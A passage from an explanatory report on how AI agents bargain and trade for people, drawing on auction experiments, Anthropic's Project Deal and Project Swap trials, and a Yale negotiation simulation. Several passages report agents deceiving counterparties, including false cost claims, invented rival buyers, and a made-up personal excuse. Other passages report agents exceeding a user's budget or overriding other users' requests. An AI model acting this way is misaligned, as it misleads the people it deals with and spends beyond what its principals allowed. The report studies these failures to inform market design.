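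Parkes later co-authored both of the auction studies above. Their results support the prediction only for some models. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku deviated further from the theory than people did, while GPT-5 mini was much closer. The matching experiment supports the prediction, since the models were more truthful than people under deferred acceptance and almost perfectly truthful under random serial dictatorship.

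A badly designed rule is more dangerous when agents behave more as theory predicts. Hoshino and colleagues note from earlier research that people under the Boston rule often know they should misreport but choose the wrong lie. The language models they tested usually gained by lying, at least when the models knew everyone's preferences. The researchers conclude that markets for AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets for people.

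The theory also assumes that participants respond to a rule's incentives and not to its wording, but even fairly strong models can fail badly at this. Their mistakes may also be more alike than people's. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed second-price auctions, about 40 percent of the older models' written plans exactly duplicated another plan by the same model with the same instructions and value. If many firms use the same model, one confusing description could make all their delegates misreport in the same direction. A designer should therefore test a rule's exact wording on each participating model, and retest when a model changes.

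## Trials of agents negotiating freely for people

In the laboratory experiments, researchers gave each agent exact preferences to negotiate for. An agent that works for a real person first has to learn that person's preferences, often from a short conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two trials in which agents did this and then negotiated with one another. Neither trial used a truthful mechanism, so the results are a baseline that such a mechanism would have to improve on.

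### A market for used belongings

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees again.

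Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods in only one version, which was all-Opus, and they didn't learn which version it was until they had answered a survey. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

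The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same seller and buyer agreed on $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals, so these averages may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

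The participants didn't seem to notice the disadvantage of having a weaker model. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who lose money because of a weaker agent may therefore never complain.

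Some participants asked their agents to be nice, and others told them to lowball. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant.

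An asking price is part of what a seller reports to their agent, so these figures raise the possibility that sellers could gain by exaggerating it. They don't establish this, because the sellers who asked for more may have owned better things.

More detailed instructions may also matter more than a general request to be tough. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In more than 180,000 negotiations, the agents followed some classic principles of human bargaining but also used tactics specific to AI.

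### How much a better bargainer takes

Simulations can measure each side's gain exactly, because researchers set the highest price the buyer will pay and the lowest the seller will accept. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations at Yale between five models. Each side's limit was secret. The seller named a price first, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree. They could chat freely but made binding offers through separate commands, so software could record every offer.

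Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 400 of these, some price would have benefited both sides. The table shows how much of the possible gain each model captured on those products.

| Model | Buyer's share in completed deals | Seller's share in completed deals | Buyer's share, counting failed deals as zero | Seller's share, counting failed deals as zero |
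|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 50% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 21% | 55% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the ranking matters less than the size of the gaps. A Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer kept 12 percent of the gain against an o3 seller, while an o3 buyer kept 62 percent against a DeepSeek V3 seller.

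As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close the deal. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Despite this hard bargaining, it completed 98 percent of possible deals as a buyer and 96 percent as a seller, the highest rates in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but completed only 86 percent.

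For the other 200 products, no price could benefit both sides, so the agents should have walked away. They nearly always did, except when o3 was buying from a weaker seller. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Buyers' agents can also exceed their limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500.

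Some of these failures may come from training. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gain they captured, but when the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, it completed only 49 percent of possible deals, down from 97 percent. Reinforcement learning restored the completion rate but eliminated the increase in the models' share. The outcome reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a losing price, so it didn't teach the models to prefer walking away. After this training, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5 percent of the cases where it should have walked away, up from 0.25 percent.

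*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents, which update probabilities as they learn, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models gained about the same amount.

### False claims about prices and rivals

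A seller that opens at three times the lowest price it would accept hides that price without stating anything false. In other experiments, agents have made false claims. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The seller claimed that 25 was below its cost. Like Erika with her piano, it later held out for more and lost the sale. It turned down a final price of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer a gain of 0.6, so both got nothing.

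Some claims are misleading without being clearly false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives the example of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 but offered $1.95 as a "fair price" to a buyer that didn't know its limit. But the paper found that agents with an information advantage made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they got no better price. Language models therefore don't yet exploit private information as fully as bargaining theory predicts, and a more skilled agent might gain more from it.

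Some agents also make up competing offers or buyers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented alternative offers they could take if the talks failed, and that o4-mini did this most. In *EvoEmo* (2025), an evolutionary process selected sellers for the price they achieved, and some began to claim falsely that another buyer was interested. The paper attributes this to an objective that rewarded high prices and barely penalised the methods used to get them.

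These cases show that agents sometimes misstate their principals' positions when haggling, but not how often they would do so for real people. Project Deal's main results cover prices, sales and satisfaction, not whether agents were truthful about their owners' limits. Its agents did make up personal details, though, and one blamed a delay on being busy moving into a new place.

### What delegates don't know

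An honest, skilled agent can still make poor trades if it misunderstands its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees across six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agent then traded on an open floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings of the same books matched theirs on 61 percent of pairs.

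Ten books make 45 pairs, so an average agent got about 27 right, when it would have got 22 or 23 by guessing. Guessing may be too easy a standard, because people share many preferences. An agent that put popular books first might beat 50 percent without any chat, as Ellis and Huang's uninformed agent did with gambles.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier trial, the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did.

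In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the agent lacked information about what he owned, and a better price wouldn't have made up for that.

### What a posted price would change

If the market had posted a price of $50 instead of letting the agents haggle, the seller of the folding bike would have received $50 with either model, as long as the buyer's agent accepted.

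The Yale simulation makes it possible to calculate what this would cost in lost trades. For an item listed on Craigslist at $100, the researchers drew the seller's lowest price evenly from $30 to $45 and the buyer's highest price evenly from $20 to $105. If all delegates accept prices that benefit their principals, two possible posted prices compare as follows:

| Posted price | Share of all possible gains achieved | Buyers' part of those gains | Sellers' part of those gains |
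|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| $65 | 83% | 42% | 58% |

At $45, every seller accepts, so the only worthwhile trades lost are those with buyers whose limit is below $45, and these trades would have produced little gain. The price the designer chooses, rather than the delegates' skill, then determines how the two sides split the gains. To give sellers a larger share, the designer must raise the price, which loses more trades.

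The $45 price does so well because the designer knows that no seller needs more. A real marketplace would have to estimate a price from something like past sales, which is harder for a broken bike than for a new phone.

A posted price also doesn't correct a delegate's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a bike is worth $60 to a buyer and the posted price is $50. A well-informed delegate would always buy it, and the buyer would gain $10. If the delegate's estimate of that worth is equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $80, the delegate will refuse one time in four, and the average gain falls to $7.50. A delegate that ignores its budget, like the one that bought the iPhone, could also accept a posted price of $900. But its principal could catch this more easily, by approving or rejecting the fixed price without judging any haggling.

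### A lottery with a delegate that misorders pairs

Random serial dictatorship could replace haggling over the books. Suppose two people will each receive one of two books, and they prefer different ones. Each values their favourite at 10 and the other book at 4, so the total is 20 if both get their favourite and 8 if neither does. Each person's delegate ranks the books correctly 61 percent of the time, independently of the other delegate.

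Under the lottery, both people get their favourites whenever the delegate drawn first orders the books correctly. This happens 61 percent of the time, so the total averages 0.61 × 20 + 0.39 × 8 = 15.3.

Suppose instead that each person starts with one of the books at random, and the delegates swap if both think their own person would gain. If both people start with the wrong book, the delegates swap 37 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.61), and the total averages 12.5. If both start with their favourite, the delegates mistakenly swap 15 percent of the time (0.39 × 0.39), and the total averages 18.2. The two starting points are equally likely, so the overall average is again 15.3. The lottery does no better than voluntary swaps here because the whole loss comes from the delegates' errors about their own principals' preferences.

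Better information would raise the total under either procedure:

| Chance that each delegate orders the books correctly | Average total value |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 14.0 |
| 61% | 15.3 |
| 80% | 17.6 |
| 100% | 20.0 |

The example probably overstates the loss at 61 percent, because that figure is an average over all pairs and delegates are likely to do better when a person strongly prefers one book. Mistakes about books that a person likes almost equally cause little loss.

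The lottery matters more when both people want the same book. If both delegates know this, each person gets it half the time, regardless of who has the better negotiator. But a delegate that understands its principal better still has an advantage. If one delegate identifies its principal's favourite 80 percent of the time and the other does so 61 percent of the time, the first person gets the book 59.5 percent of the time, because the other delegate sometimes leaves it behind. A stronger model could therefore benefit its user by interviewing them better, but not by bluffing.

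A person can also correct a ranking before the delegate submits it, which is easier than checking a bargaining plan.

### Rules of conduct for delegates

When people still haggle through agents, the companies that supply the agents can restrict how the agents behave. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that, before letting its own agents haggle for people, Anthropic has been consulting law firms to learn how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

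A rule against false statements would prohibit a delegate from inventing a rival buyer or overstating its principal's cost, but would still let it open at three times that cost and concede slowly, as o3 did in the Yale simulation. A stricter rule requiring full disclosure could harm the principal. If a delegate had to reveal that the buyer it represented valued a bike at $60, the seller could insist on $60 and leave the buyer with no gain.

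Enforcing even the narrower rule requires comparing what a delegate says with what its principal told it. A company that supplies both delegates could do this, but two competing companies would each have only half of the evidence. Under a posted price, nobody needs to check what the delegates say, because it can't change the price.

People could also share one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared this with giving each person a separate agent, using simulated users in four everyday settings, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse with separate agents. Some of these agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

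Agents shared a budget better when they had a designated leader and clearly stated priorities, and they handled food orders better when they were blocked from ordering until they had read their messages. A single agent shared by all users avoids some of these coordination problems. Like a mechanism, it collects everyone's wishes and chooses an outcome, but users may gain by exaggerating what they want unless it chooses by a strategy-proof rule.
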